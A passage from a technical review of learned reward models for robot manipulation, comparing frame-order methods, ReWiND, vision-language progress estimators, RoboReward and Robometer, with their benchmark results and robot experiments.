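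A single distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress on long tasks. Folding a crumpled shirt takes many indirect steps, and a half-finished fold may look no closer to the final picture than a flat shirt. Goal distance is also unsuitable for tasks whose stages look alike. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that a goal picture specifies physical details that are hard to put into words, but that the score can change with the viewpoint, the robot's body, the appearance of objects and the layout of the scene. A new camera position may therefore need a new goal picture.

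The experiments here date from 2017 to 2023, and both surveys now treat them as the start of a longer development. Most newer reward models take their goal from language, and many use a sequence of frames instead of one. According to Liang and colleagues, recent models also train on failed and partly completed robot attempts, whereas VIP and LIV learned mainly from videos of people completing tasks correctly. This should help with detours and look-alike states, but the improvement is hard to measure because the results for VIP and LIV are success rates on short tasks, while those for SARM and Grana are mostly errors in estimated progress on long ones.

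Newer models have not solved this problem either. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on real robot videos and found that their moment-by-moment scores still tracked how far an attempt had run more closely than the state of the task. Goal distance also still takes less computation. VIP's image network is small enough to score every frame while a robot practises, whereas GPT-6 Astra is far too slow for that.

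## Measuring progress from the order of frames

Several methods build a progress score from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, without stage labels or a goal picture. Every video contains this order, and later frames are usually closer to completion. For example, when a task requires a robot to let go of a knob and grip it again, letting go makes the scene look less like the goal picture. But in a successful demonstration the second grip comes later than the first, so a score based on frame order can count it as progress.

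### Labels from the clock

The cheapest label is the frame count that SARM replaced, $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames. A network $R$ looks at the frames so far, $o_{1:t}$, and learns to reduce the error

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t})-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 .$$

Nobody has to watch the video to produce these labels.

The labels are accurate only if the demonstrator always moves towards the goal, and at a constant pace. Even when they are accurate, a network can predict them by estimating how long the video has been running, because all the training videos succeed. Its score would then rise just as smoothly for a robot that made no progress, such as one waving its arm in the air.

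In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, an early response to this problem, Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) learned a "goal proximity" from both demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, and used it as a dense reward. According to *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), the label of a demonstration frame shrinks exponentially with the number of steps left, which can be written as $\delta^{T-t}$ with $\delta$ a little below 1. If $\delta$ is 0.95, a frame ten steps from the end gets 0.60 whether the video has 50 frames or 200, whereas $t/T$ would give it 0.80 in the short video and 0.95 in the long one.

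States from the robot's own rollouts get a target of 0, so the network can't give them a high score just because time has passed. The reward for a step is the change in proximity, and training alternates between updating the network and the policy. Lee and colleagues report that the method generalised better than earlier imitation methods in navigation, locomotion and manipulation, even when the demonstrations covered only some of the states.

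However, the zero target also penalises good behaviour. A state that the robot reaches by a shorter route than any demonstrator took still gets a 0, and *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* argues that this discourages exploration. If the robot reaches a state that appears in the demonstrations, the network gets two conflicting targets for it and predicts a value between them.

### Ranking pairs of frames

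Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, dropped the assumption of a constant pace. Their network gives every frame a score $u$ and trains on pairs of frames from the same video. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that frame $i$ comes after frame $j$,

$$P(i\text{ after }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}},$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the true order probable. If the earlier frame has a score of 1 and the later one a score of 3, the probability is 0.88. A demonstrator who takes twice as long over the same movements produces the same order, so slow and fast videos no longer contradict each other.

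The order of frames alone doesn't determine how far apart their scores are. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 put three frames in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 30. The learned score may therefore jump during a trivial movement and barely change during an important one.

A ranking learned only from successes is also unreliable everywhere else. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional maze and 20 demonstrations of the route through it. The ranking gave high scores to regions that no demonstrator had entered, and always moving towards a higher score didn't necessarily lead to the goal. Their remedy is a classifier that learns, while the robot practises, to tell demonstration frames from the robot's own. If $D$ is the classifier's probability that a frame comes from a demonstration, the reward is

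$$\hat r=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}+\alpha\log\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1, a frame loses 2.2 in reward if $D$ is 0.1 and gains 2.2 if $D$ is 0.9. The reward is highest in states that belong late in the task and also look like the demonstrations. Unlike goal proximity, this method leaves the ranking itself unchanged, but the reward still shifts throughout training as the classifier learns. The limitations Yang and colleagues list include the difficulty of keeping such training stable and the classifier's sensitivity to background changes.

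They tested the reward on eight simulated tasks from Meta-World and six tasks with a real arm. In simulation it clearly beat the other methods on four tasks, but a method that matches whole trajectories did noticeably better at opening doors and pushing. The real arm learned even the harder tasks in under two hours of practice. They also tested a similar reward with only the classifier, which can keep a robot near the demonstrations but gives little indication of which way to go. It failed on drawing, opening a drawer and pushing an object past an obstacle. When sweeping, it left 60% of the objects on the table, while the reward with the ranking left none.

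Both of these methods need a new reward for each task. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, trained one network for many tasks by giving it a caption $c$ as well as the video so far. Its ranking loss,

$$\sum_{t}\max\big(S(v_{1:t},c)-S(v_{1:t+1},c),\,0\big),$$

charges the network only when the score $S$ falls. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 costs 0.1, while a rise or a flat stretch costs nothing. Since a constant score would satisfy this loss perfectly, a further term, borrowed from CLIP, requires each caption to match its own video better than the others. The training data can also include real failures, which serve as videos that match no caption.

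Alakuijala and colleagues collected 40 successes for each of 50 Meta-World tasks, and made 1,600 failures by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. In one experiment, they trained the reward on 40 tasks and used it to train policies on six others. They measured success after the amount of training a hand-written reward would have needed to solve each task. Policies trained with the learned reward and a success signal succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 41% for those trained with the success signal alone. The policies received exact object positions from the simulator, so only the reward depended on images.

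The gain was much smaller when Alakuijala and colleagues trained the reward model without Meta-World videos, using 698,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. The average success rate over 25 simulated tasks was 63%, compared with 58% for the success signal alone, both with a reported spread of 4 points.

### Playing the video backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) returns to the $t/T$ label but changes the videos. During training, a demonstration plays forwards to a random frame $i$ and then backwards for $k$ frames, with the labels falling as it reverses. If the reversal starts just after a robot grasps a cup, the clip looks as if the robot grasped the cup and then lost it.

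For example, the five frames of a demonstration might be labelled 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Reversing the video at the third frame produces the clip in the table. A network that only counts frames gives the same output for this clip as for the original.

| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of the original video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Label | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
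| Output of the counting network | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The counting network has no error on the original video but a total error of 0.80 on the rewound one. If both versions appear equally often, the best outputs from counting alone are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which give a total error of 0.20 on each version. The network has to use the pictures to bring both errors to zero. Zhang, Luo and colleagues rewind each training video with 80% probability. In a tenth of the rewound clips, only the last three frames run backwards, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed.

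The network is a transformer, which normally receives a position mark for every frame. It needs some information about order, because a video of pushing looks much like a reversed video of pulling. But the method samples every video evenly down to 16 frames, so the eighth frame of a complete demonstration always has the label 0.5, and the network could predict progress from the position marks alone. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame. The network may still have a weaker clue to each frame's position, since its output for a late frame draws on more frames than its output for an early one.

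An experiment with marks on every frame confirmed the danger. The marks raised the rank correlation between the score and the frame order from 0.79 to 0.85 on demonstrations of new tasks, but they made the model worse at distinguishing a robot's good attempts from its bad ones.

To connect the score to the instruction, the network also learns to output 0 when the video and the instruction don't match, and a language model writes five to ten alternative wordings for each task. The training data consists of about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment and a small set of demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings.

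### What ReWiND taught its robots

For the simulated experiments, Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained the reward model on 20 Meta-World tasks with five demonstrations each. They then collected failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts of 17 other tasks, and checked whether the average rewards put the three groups in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was always right.

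| Reward model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.56 |
| LIV, further trained on the demonstrations | 0.47 |
| GVL | 0.32 |
| Video-Language Critic | −0.18 |

Rewinding accounts for much of ReWiND's lead, although there were only two rollouts of each kind per task. The result for *Video-Language Critic* probably reflects its small training set of 100 demonstrations. The paper's own experiment on new tasks used about 1,600 successes and 1,300 failures.

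Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained policies on the demonstrations, then had them practise eight new tasks for 100,000 steps, with three runs per task. Policies that practised with ReWiND's reward succeeded 79% of the time, averaged over the middle half of the results. The success rate was about 40% with *Video-Language Critic* and close to zero with a success signal alone. The researchers chose these eight tasks because the policy already behaved reasonably on them before practice, so the result doesn't apply to tasks where the robot starts with no useful movements.

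They repeated the test with two small real arms, using five demonstrations per task for the reward and ten for the policy. The five tasks included folding a towel, opening a bin among clutter and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box. An hour of practice per task raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%, while an hour with *Video-Language Critic* raised it from 8% to 10%.

A person reset the scene after every attempt and told the software when the robot had succeeded, which added a bonus to the progress score. *Video-Language Critic* received the same bonus, so the bonus can't explain the difference between it and ReWiND. Zhang, Luo and colleagues needed a person to judge success because the highest score that ReWiND gives varies from one new task to another, so they could not use a fixed threshold.

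They also describe two kinds of failure. The score tracked progress poorly in a demonstration of dish-scrubbing, probably because the sponge was partly hidden and the Open X-Embodiment recordings contained no two-armed robots. Practice didn't correct a policy that confidently performed the wrong task, partly because the training procedure kept the policy close to its starting point.

### Asking a general model

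In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced generative value learning (GVL), which estimates progress without training a reward model. They gave 30 frames and a description of the task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from Google, and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in chronological order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whether or not the attempt succeeded. Ma, Hejna and colleagues suspect that this tendency came from the ordered videos in the model's general training.

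GVL therefore shuffles the frames. Suppose the prompt shows five frames in the order 4, 1, 5, 2, 3. If the model estimates the progress in each frame correctly, it might output 70, 10, 90, 30 and 50, which become 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 when the software puts the frames back in order. If it just counted upwards and output 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the reordered values would be 30, 70, 90, 10 and 50, so counting no longer produces a believable progress curve.

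The prompt identifies the first frame of the video. Without this information, many sequences, such as a drawer opening, would make equal sense in reverse. The model also gives all its estimates in one reply, so it can take earlier estimates into account when making later ones. The prompt, as reproduced in *ROVER* (2025), includes a warning that the robot may be unskilled, and it allows negative percentages.

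To test the method on many tasks, Ma, Hejna and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the percentages and the true frame order in recordings by skilled operators. This test favours any score that rises with time, although shuffling the frames prevents the model from doing well by simply giving rising percentages in the order shown. In 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets, most correlations were strongly positive. On RT-1, a large set of human-operated recordings, the average was 0.74, but it dropped to −0.08 when the model saw one frame at a time. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one worked example of the same task. A video of a person could also serve as an example.

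Ma, Hejna and colleagues then used the scores to weight demonstrations, much as VIP's reward had been used, and tested the policies on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot. Over 70 trials, some with partial credit, the success rate was 57% with the weights and 54% without. The effect varied widely between tasks. Closing a laptop improved from 6.5 successes in ten to 9, but opening a drawer fell from 6 to 4 and removing gears from 7 to 4.67. The scores for those last two tasks had the lowest correlations with frame order, 0.09 and 0.19, because the overhead camera barely showed the progress. A low correlation on the demonstrations may therefore be a useful sign that the scores should not be used.

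GVL also needs a strong model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, its percentages were nearly useless. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, blame the difficulty of writing well-calibrated numbers, not a failure to understand the video. Their method never asks for a number. It shows the model the video so far, adds the claim that the robot completes the task, and reads off the probability that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) would be "True". The score is

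$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid o_{1:t},\text{instruction}).$$

If the probability rises through 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the scores are −4.6, −3.0, −1.6 and −0.7. To draw a progress curve, the method rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which gives 0, 0.41, 0.77 and 1. It can do this only after the rollout has ended, and even a failed attempt gets a 1 at its best moment, as if it had succeeded. Chen, Harrison and colleagues therefore use the rescaled values only within a single video and compare different rollouts by their raw probabilities.

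On 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks, the stretched scores had an average error of 0.126 against labels based on human-marked subtasks. GVL with the same Qwen model had an error of 0.392, larger than always answering 0.5 would give if the labels were evenly spread. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL followed the frame order better than *TOPReward*, perhaps because Google's software requires the question to be in a chat format. That format also lowered *TOPReward*'s accuracy with other models.

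*TOPReward* leaves the frames in chronological order. It avoids a written series of rising numbers, but the model might still rate a longer clip as more complete because more has happened in it. Chen, Harrison and colleagues checked whether the score depended on the instruction. The average final score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, which corresponds to a probability about 29 times lower. The score therefore doesn't depend on clip length alone, though clip length may still influence it.

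A test with 150 successes and 129 failures on a small real arm is more informative. The method combined several such probabilities and scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, about as often as Robometer, a model trained for the purpose. Using weights from *TOPReward* in policy training raised the total score on six tasks from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60, with partial credit for partly completed attempts. But in the SARM2 comparison, *TOPReward*'s error was three times that of a ReWiND model trained on the same tasks. A general model avoids this training, but training on a few demonstrations may still give a more accurate score.

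### When later is not closer

If a demonstrator stops to think during frames 4 to 7 of a ten-frame video, the same picture gets labels of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A network given single frames learns the average, 0.55, which does little harm, but one given the whole video so far can distinguish the four moments and learn that waiting counts as progress. Rewinding partly prevents this, because a clip that reverses during the pause shows the same still pictures with falling labels. Ranking handles pauses better, because its loss on identical frames is lowest when their scores are equal.

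When demonstrations run at different speeds, similar states can get contradictory labels, as Chen, Yu and colleagues found for a flattened T-shirt. SARM fixes this with marked subtasks. Ranking avoids it too, but neither ranking nor a plain $t/T$ label can handle a retry. Suppose a person grips a door handle 30% of the way through the video, slips off at 50% and grips it again at 70%. If a network can't tell the two grips apart, the average label for a grip is 0.5, the same as the label for slipping off, so the robot gains nothing by gripping the handle. If it can tell them apart, it learns that slipping off after the first grip raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5. For ranking, the video gives one pair in which the grip comes before the slip and another in which it comes after.

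Repetitive tasks have no unique order of frames. Ma, Hejna and colleagues mention wiping and stirring, where frames from different strokes may look the same. Measuring progress from frame order also assumes, as *Rank2Reward* states, that the demonstrations are optimal and always make progress. This assumption suits a practised operator's short push or reach better than an ordinary person's attempt to fold a crumpled shirt.

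Rewinding adds setbacks to such data, but only setbacks that retrace a success. A rewound clip shows a lifted cup going back down the way it came up, but a dropped cup falls and may land on its side and roll away. A rewound pouring video shows liquid rising back into the bottle, whereas a real failure leaves it on the table. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some clips are physically impossible and argue that they do no harm because a robot will never produce them. That may be true, but the data still lacks examples of real spills.

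Training on rewound demonstrations does help reward models judge real setbacks. SARM's ability to classify real T-shirt rollouts depended heavily on rewinding. In one of ReWiND's examples, a simulated robot stuck near a button gets a sensible score, although rewound clips never show a robot standing still. But rewinding a good demonstration could not have produced the odd grip on the whiteboard stand that SPIRAL had to correct.

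## Reward models trained across many tasks

A reward model for one task needs recordings of that task. SARM annotated 700 for a T-shirt, and ReWiND recorded five for each task that its real arms practised. A model already trained on many tasks can instead be given only an instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and a video of the robot's attempt. RoboReward and Robometer, both from 2026, are two such models. RoboReward grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5, while Robometer estimates progress at every frame.

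### One grade per attempt

Before building the dataset for *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of score works best as a learned reward. On three simulated tasks, they trained models to predict success (0 or 1), progress as a number between 0 and 1, or progress in five levels, then trained policies on each model's output. Policies trained on either progress score learned nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, but policies trained on predicted success did much worse. This may be because a mistake about success changes the whole reward, while a mistake of one progress level changes it only slightly.

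Lee and colleagues chose the five levels because people can assign them more consistently than a continuous number. The grade depends only on how the attempt ends.

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
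| 5 | Every requirement is met |

### Making failures out of successes

Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, where every recording is a successful demonstration. A model trained on these alone could fit the data by giving every video a 5. Lee and colleagues therefore made failed examples from the successful videos in two ways.

One way is to keep the video and change the instruction. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video scores 5 for that instruction. It gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, processes one frame per second, describes what happened and plans instructions that the video falls short of by different amounts. A smaller language model writes one instruction for each grade from 1 to 4. GPT-5 mini then checks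 the results and rejects any that don't fit the video or the grading scale.

The other way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. For example, a drawer video that stops when the gripper reaches the handle shows an unfinished attempt. The software cuts each video at several fixed fractions of its length. Because a task may already be complete well before the recording ends, GPT-5 mini checks the grades again.

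Lee and colleagues added real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials in which people scored each attempt from 0 to 100. This produced 45,072 training examples, which they used to train two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The resulting models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, are named for their four and eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

### A benchmark built in the same way

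RoboRewardBench, the accompanying test, contains 2,831 examples from the same collections, with tasks that don't appear in the training set. A person checked each example and discarded those with the wrong grade. The score is the mean absolute error, where answering 4 when the right grade is 5 counts as an error of 1. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give a score of 1.2.

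Lee and colleagues compared 22 models available at the end of 2025. The table shows some of the results, with the error on RoboArena's real attempts in the last column.

| Model | Overall error | RoboArena error |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
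| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, no reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The reward training reduced the 8B model's overall error by a quarter. GPT-5 mini's good result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 mini also planned the altered instructions and filtered the grades, and the people who verified the test examples saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where the grades started as human scores, GPT-5 mini had a slightly higher error than the 8B Qwen model without reward training.

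The overall error is an average over 23 groups of videos, one for each source. RoboArena supplies over a third of the test videos but counts for only 1/23 of the average, so the ranking depends mostly on altered instructions and shortened videos. This weighting also affects the experiment in which Lee and colleagues removed these examples from the 4B model's training. The model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its RoboArena error stayed about the same (0.806 with the altered examples and 0.797 without). They conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, is too narrow to teach a general model. But the results could also mean that the altered examples mainly prepared the model for similar test examples.

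Accuracy varied a great deal between sources. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels, so its average error may not apply to a new robot.

### Practice with RoboReward, and three wrong grades

For a test on a real arm, Lee and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in several steps. They used DSRL, a training method that leaves the policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it. The robot practised two tasks that were not in RoboReward's training data, for 6,000 steps each, with at most 70 steps per attempt. It received a reward only at the end of an attempt, from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind robotics model. The table shows the success rates in 20 trials.

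| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward had ten successes on the monkey task, compared with two for Gemini. It had five fewer successes than the human reward on that task and two fewer on the drawer task, which could be chance with so few trials. RoboReward's training set included nearly 4,000 examples from the same model of arm used in these tests.

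Lee and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one attempt at the drawer task, the gripper missed the handle and collapsed to the right of it. The drawer stayed closed, but Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave 2 out of 5 to another attempt, in which the robot pulled the drawer open. In the other task, Gemini gave a 5 to an attempt in which the robot held the monkey above the towel without clearly putting it down.

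When asked to describe the same videos, Gemini identified the objects correctly but got the decisive moments wrong. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. For the open drawer, its description stopped with the gripper about to grasp. It seems to have assumed the usual course of the action in the first case and missed the end of the video in the second. In training, the mistaken 5 would reinforce a movement that fails, while the 2 would only weakly reinforce one that works.

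### Learning from comparisons

RoboReward learned from real failures only where people had scored them. Most failed rollouts have no scores, which are hard to produce. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and picks it up again, someone has to decide how much progress each frame represents. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train on failed rollouts without progress labels, although this still requires knowing which rollouts failed.

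Robometer is based on the 4B version of Qwen3-VL and has three outputs:

- *Progress*, a number from 0 to 1 for each frame. It depends only on the frames so far, so the robot can use it during an attempt.
- *Success*, the probability at each frame that the task is complete.
- *Preference*, the probability that the first of two videos carries out the instruction better than the second.

The training loss is the sum of the errors in the three outputs,

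$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{preference}}.$$

For a successful demonstration, the progress label is the fraction of frames elapsed, $t/T$. The network divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and assigns a probability to each. If two neighbouring bins have centres at 0.45 and 0.55, a label of 0.48 puts 70% of the probability on the lower bin and 30% on the upper. The progress score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The success label is 0 before the task is finished and 1 afterwards.

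The preference loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the better video being the better one. It is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues form the pairs in three ways:

1. A successful attempt beats a failed one with the same instruction, or a more complete attempt beats a less complete one.
2. A video of the requested task beats a video of another task. The video of the wrong task also gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
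3. A demonstration played forwards beats a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, as in ReWiND.

The network always sees eight frames of each video, so it can't infer quality from length. It also processes both videos together. *Rank2Reward* instead scored each frame separately and compared the scores afterwards. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tried that approach with whole videos, their model became much worse at ranking attempts.

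### What the comparisons add

The training set, RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million entries from 21 types of robot and from people. A recording can appear more than once if several cameras filmed it. The set also includes RoboReward's training examples. About 140,000 entries, or 13%, come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those entries are simulated, so real failures are still a small part of the data.

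Comparisons also use recordings with unreliable endings. Human operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the frame count keeps rising while nothing happens. For most collections, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues looked at ten recordings, marked where the task ended and applied a common cutoff, which took about two minutes per collection. Where the endings varied too much, they used the videos only for comparisons.

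The recordings used to test the effect of the comparisons came from three universities. The scenes were not in the training data, but some of the robot types were. The ranking score in the table is the number of pairs of attempts the model ordered correctly minus the number it ordered incorrectly, divided by the number of pairs. The last column shows how much higher the final progress score was for successes than for failures.

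| Training | Correlation with frame order | Ranking score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed rollouts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons more than doubled the ranking score, and much of the gain came before training included any real failures. The correlation with frame order on successful videos hardly changed, so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement. Failed rollouts have no progress labels, so they can improve the progress score only indirectly, through the parts of the network that all three outputs share.

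### Robometer against RoboReward

On the same recordings, RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 for ranking and the 8B version scored 0.47, compared with Robometer's 0.64. Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so its larger dataset explains only part of the lead. However, the conditions favoured Robometer, because Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues gave RoboReward one frame at a time, although its developers had trained it to grade whole videos. RoboReward's five grades also produce more ties, and the usual form of this measure gives no credit for a tie.

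Results were more even on RoboReward's own benchmark, where a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75, better than RoboReward 4B (0.85) but worse than the larger 8B version (0.67). Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues don't report a result for the full Robometer on this benchmark.

They also tested Robometer and RoboReward 4B as failure detectors on 100 real attempts, 70 of which had failed. Averaged over seven tasks, Robometer caught 77% of the failures and RoboReward 4B caught 69%. But Robometer also flagged 30% of the successful attempts as failures, so stopping the robot at every alarm would interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded.

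The table summarises how the two models differ.

| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An instruction and a video of the whole attempt | An instruction and the video so far, with a second video for comparisons |
| Output | A grade from 1 to 5 | Progress, probability of success and preference |
| Source of negative examples | Altered instructions, shortened videos and real failures from RoboArena | Real and simulated failures, videos of other tasks, rewound videos and RoboReward's examples |
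| When the score arrives | After the attempt | At every frame |

### A recipe for automatic practice

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues published the settings they used to train a real robot arm with Robometer. The arm started with $\pi_0$, the policy that SARM's developers also used, and its first task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table.

1. The robot practises with DSRL, as in the RoboReward experiment, with $\pi_0$ as the unchanged policy.
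2. At each step, the reward is the progress score $p_t$ minus 1. At the step where Robometer detects success, the reward is $p_t$ with nothing subtracted.
3. The attempt ends when the probability of success exceeds 0.6, or after 240 steps. A person then resets the scene.
4. Robometer scores the saved recordings in the background, so the robot doesn't have to wait. The policy trains after each attempt.

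Subtracting 1 from the progress score matters because success ends the attempt. Suppose the robot holds the bowl just above the table, where the progress score is 0.9, with 180 steps left. Without the subtraction, waiting would earn 162 (ignoring the discount rate), while putting the bowl down in ten steps would earn about 10. With it, waiting would earn −18 and putting the bowl down would earn close to 0.

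In a second experiment, the robot had to put a toy corn cob into a pot in the first stage and put the lid on in the second. The software subtracted 2 instead of 1 during the first stage, so each step in that stage earned at most −1, the minimum for a step in the second stage. This gave the robot an incentive to move on. When Robometer detected that the corn was in the pot, the software gave $\pi_0$ the next instruction.

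Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. The table compares the results with those of RoboReward 4B, for which a grade of 5 counted as success. Each figure is from 20 trials.

| Task | Before practice | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn into the pot, then the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

False successes explain much of the gap. According to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues' appendix, 45 of the 51 successes that RoboReward reported during practice were false, while all 18 that Robometer reported were correct. RoboReward often gave a 5 when the robot had moved something other than the bowl, although its training included altered instructions meant to prevent this. It also counted corn that had fallen beside the pot as a success, so the robot moved on to the lid and learned to drop the corn in various parts of the rack.

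These results are compatible with RoboReward's own robot experiment, which used the 8B version and asked for a grade only after an attempt had ended. Here, the smaller version also determined when each attempt ended, so a single mistaken grade of 5 could stop an attempt early and reward whatever the robot had just done.

### What demonstrations still supply

The early methods inferred a goal from a few videos of one task. RoboReward and Robometer take the goal from the instruction and use demonstrations to learn what progress towards many goals looks like. Successful videos still define the top of the scale, with a score of 5 from RoboReward's developers and a progress label that rises to 1 in Robometer's data. The videos are now pooled across tasks and robots, so the user doesn't have to supply any.

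The failed examples also help resolve the earlier ambiguity about the door, where closeness to the handle and the door's angle explained the successful videos equally well. A video that ends with the gripper on the handle and the door shut can separate the two explanations if it has a lower grade or loses a comparison. A demonstration cut off at that point could do the same.

An altered instruction provides a different kind of evidence, because the robot in the video completed a task other than the one in the new instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues explain in their survey that this teaches a model to match a video to the right task. In many real failures, however, the robot attempts the right task but gets one detail of the scene wrong, for example by putting an object in the wrong place.

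### How far one model can go

The strongest argument for a general model is that it reduces the work each new task requires. Robometer needed no demonstrations of the bowl task, and a person only had to write the instruction and reset the scene. RoboReward likewise improved a policy on two tasks for which it had no training videos. A laboratory that wants a robot to practise 50 tasks could hardly annotate hundreds of recordings for each.

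In a coffee-making example from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, however, Robometer's score stalled or fell when the instruction was short and rose steadily when it described the steps in detail. For long tasks, the user may therefore still have to list the stages in words, although nobody has to mark them in videos as SARM's annotators did.

The main argument against general models is that their scores can be too coarse to reward individual steps. RoboReward gives each attempt a single grade, which doesn't show which part went well. In tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, it was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. Robometer's developers applied RoboReward to partial videos to train policies on a mix of good and bad recordings, and it worked about as well as a plain success signal.

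Robometer scores every frame it receives, but a brief slip can fall between frames. Eight frames spread over a 240-step attempt, for example, are more than 30 steps apart. Its developers also point out that it can't measure contact forces or how firmly a gripper holds an object. After additional training on the ten tasks in SARM2's comparison, Robometer's error was still about twice SARM2's.

All these comparisons share a weakness, because each team designed the test on which its own model performed best. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error on RoboRewardBench, Robometer performed best on its developers' recordings and robots, and SARM2 performed best on the tasks its developers had chosen. The survey's tests are more independent, since its authors built neither RoboReward nor Robometer. The survey also cites *CriticHack* for evidence that training against a fixed learned reward can increase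 wrong-object failures along with successes.

A general model can also be a starting point for a specialised one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer further on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 mostly failed and mostly simulated attempts at 16 tasks. Its ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 after about eight hours on one graphics processor. Qwen3-VL, which had the same additional training but not Robometer's earlier training, reached 0.07. The additional training required thousands of recordings with known outcomes, so the result doesn't show how well Robometer would adapt from a dozen videos of a new task.

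## Checking a learned reward before training on it

Before any robot trains on a learned reward, developers can test it by running it on videos of recorded attempts and comparing its scores with what happened. The test that is easiest to set up needs only successful demonstrations. More demanding tests need failed attempts, notes on what went wrong and when, and footage from several cameras. Several current reward models do very well on the easiest test and badly on the others.

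### A clock gets full marks

Researchers used to check a reward by plotting its scores for a few successful videos and looking for a smoothly rising curve. GVL, by Ma, Hejna and colleagues, turned this check into a number, value-order correlation, in order to test a general reward on hundreds of tasks. Training a policy for each task would have been impractical.

The software ranks the frames of a video by score and compares that ranking with their order in time. For $n$ frames without ties, the rank correlation is

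$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

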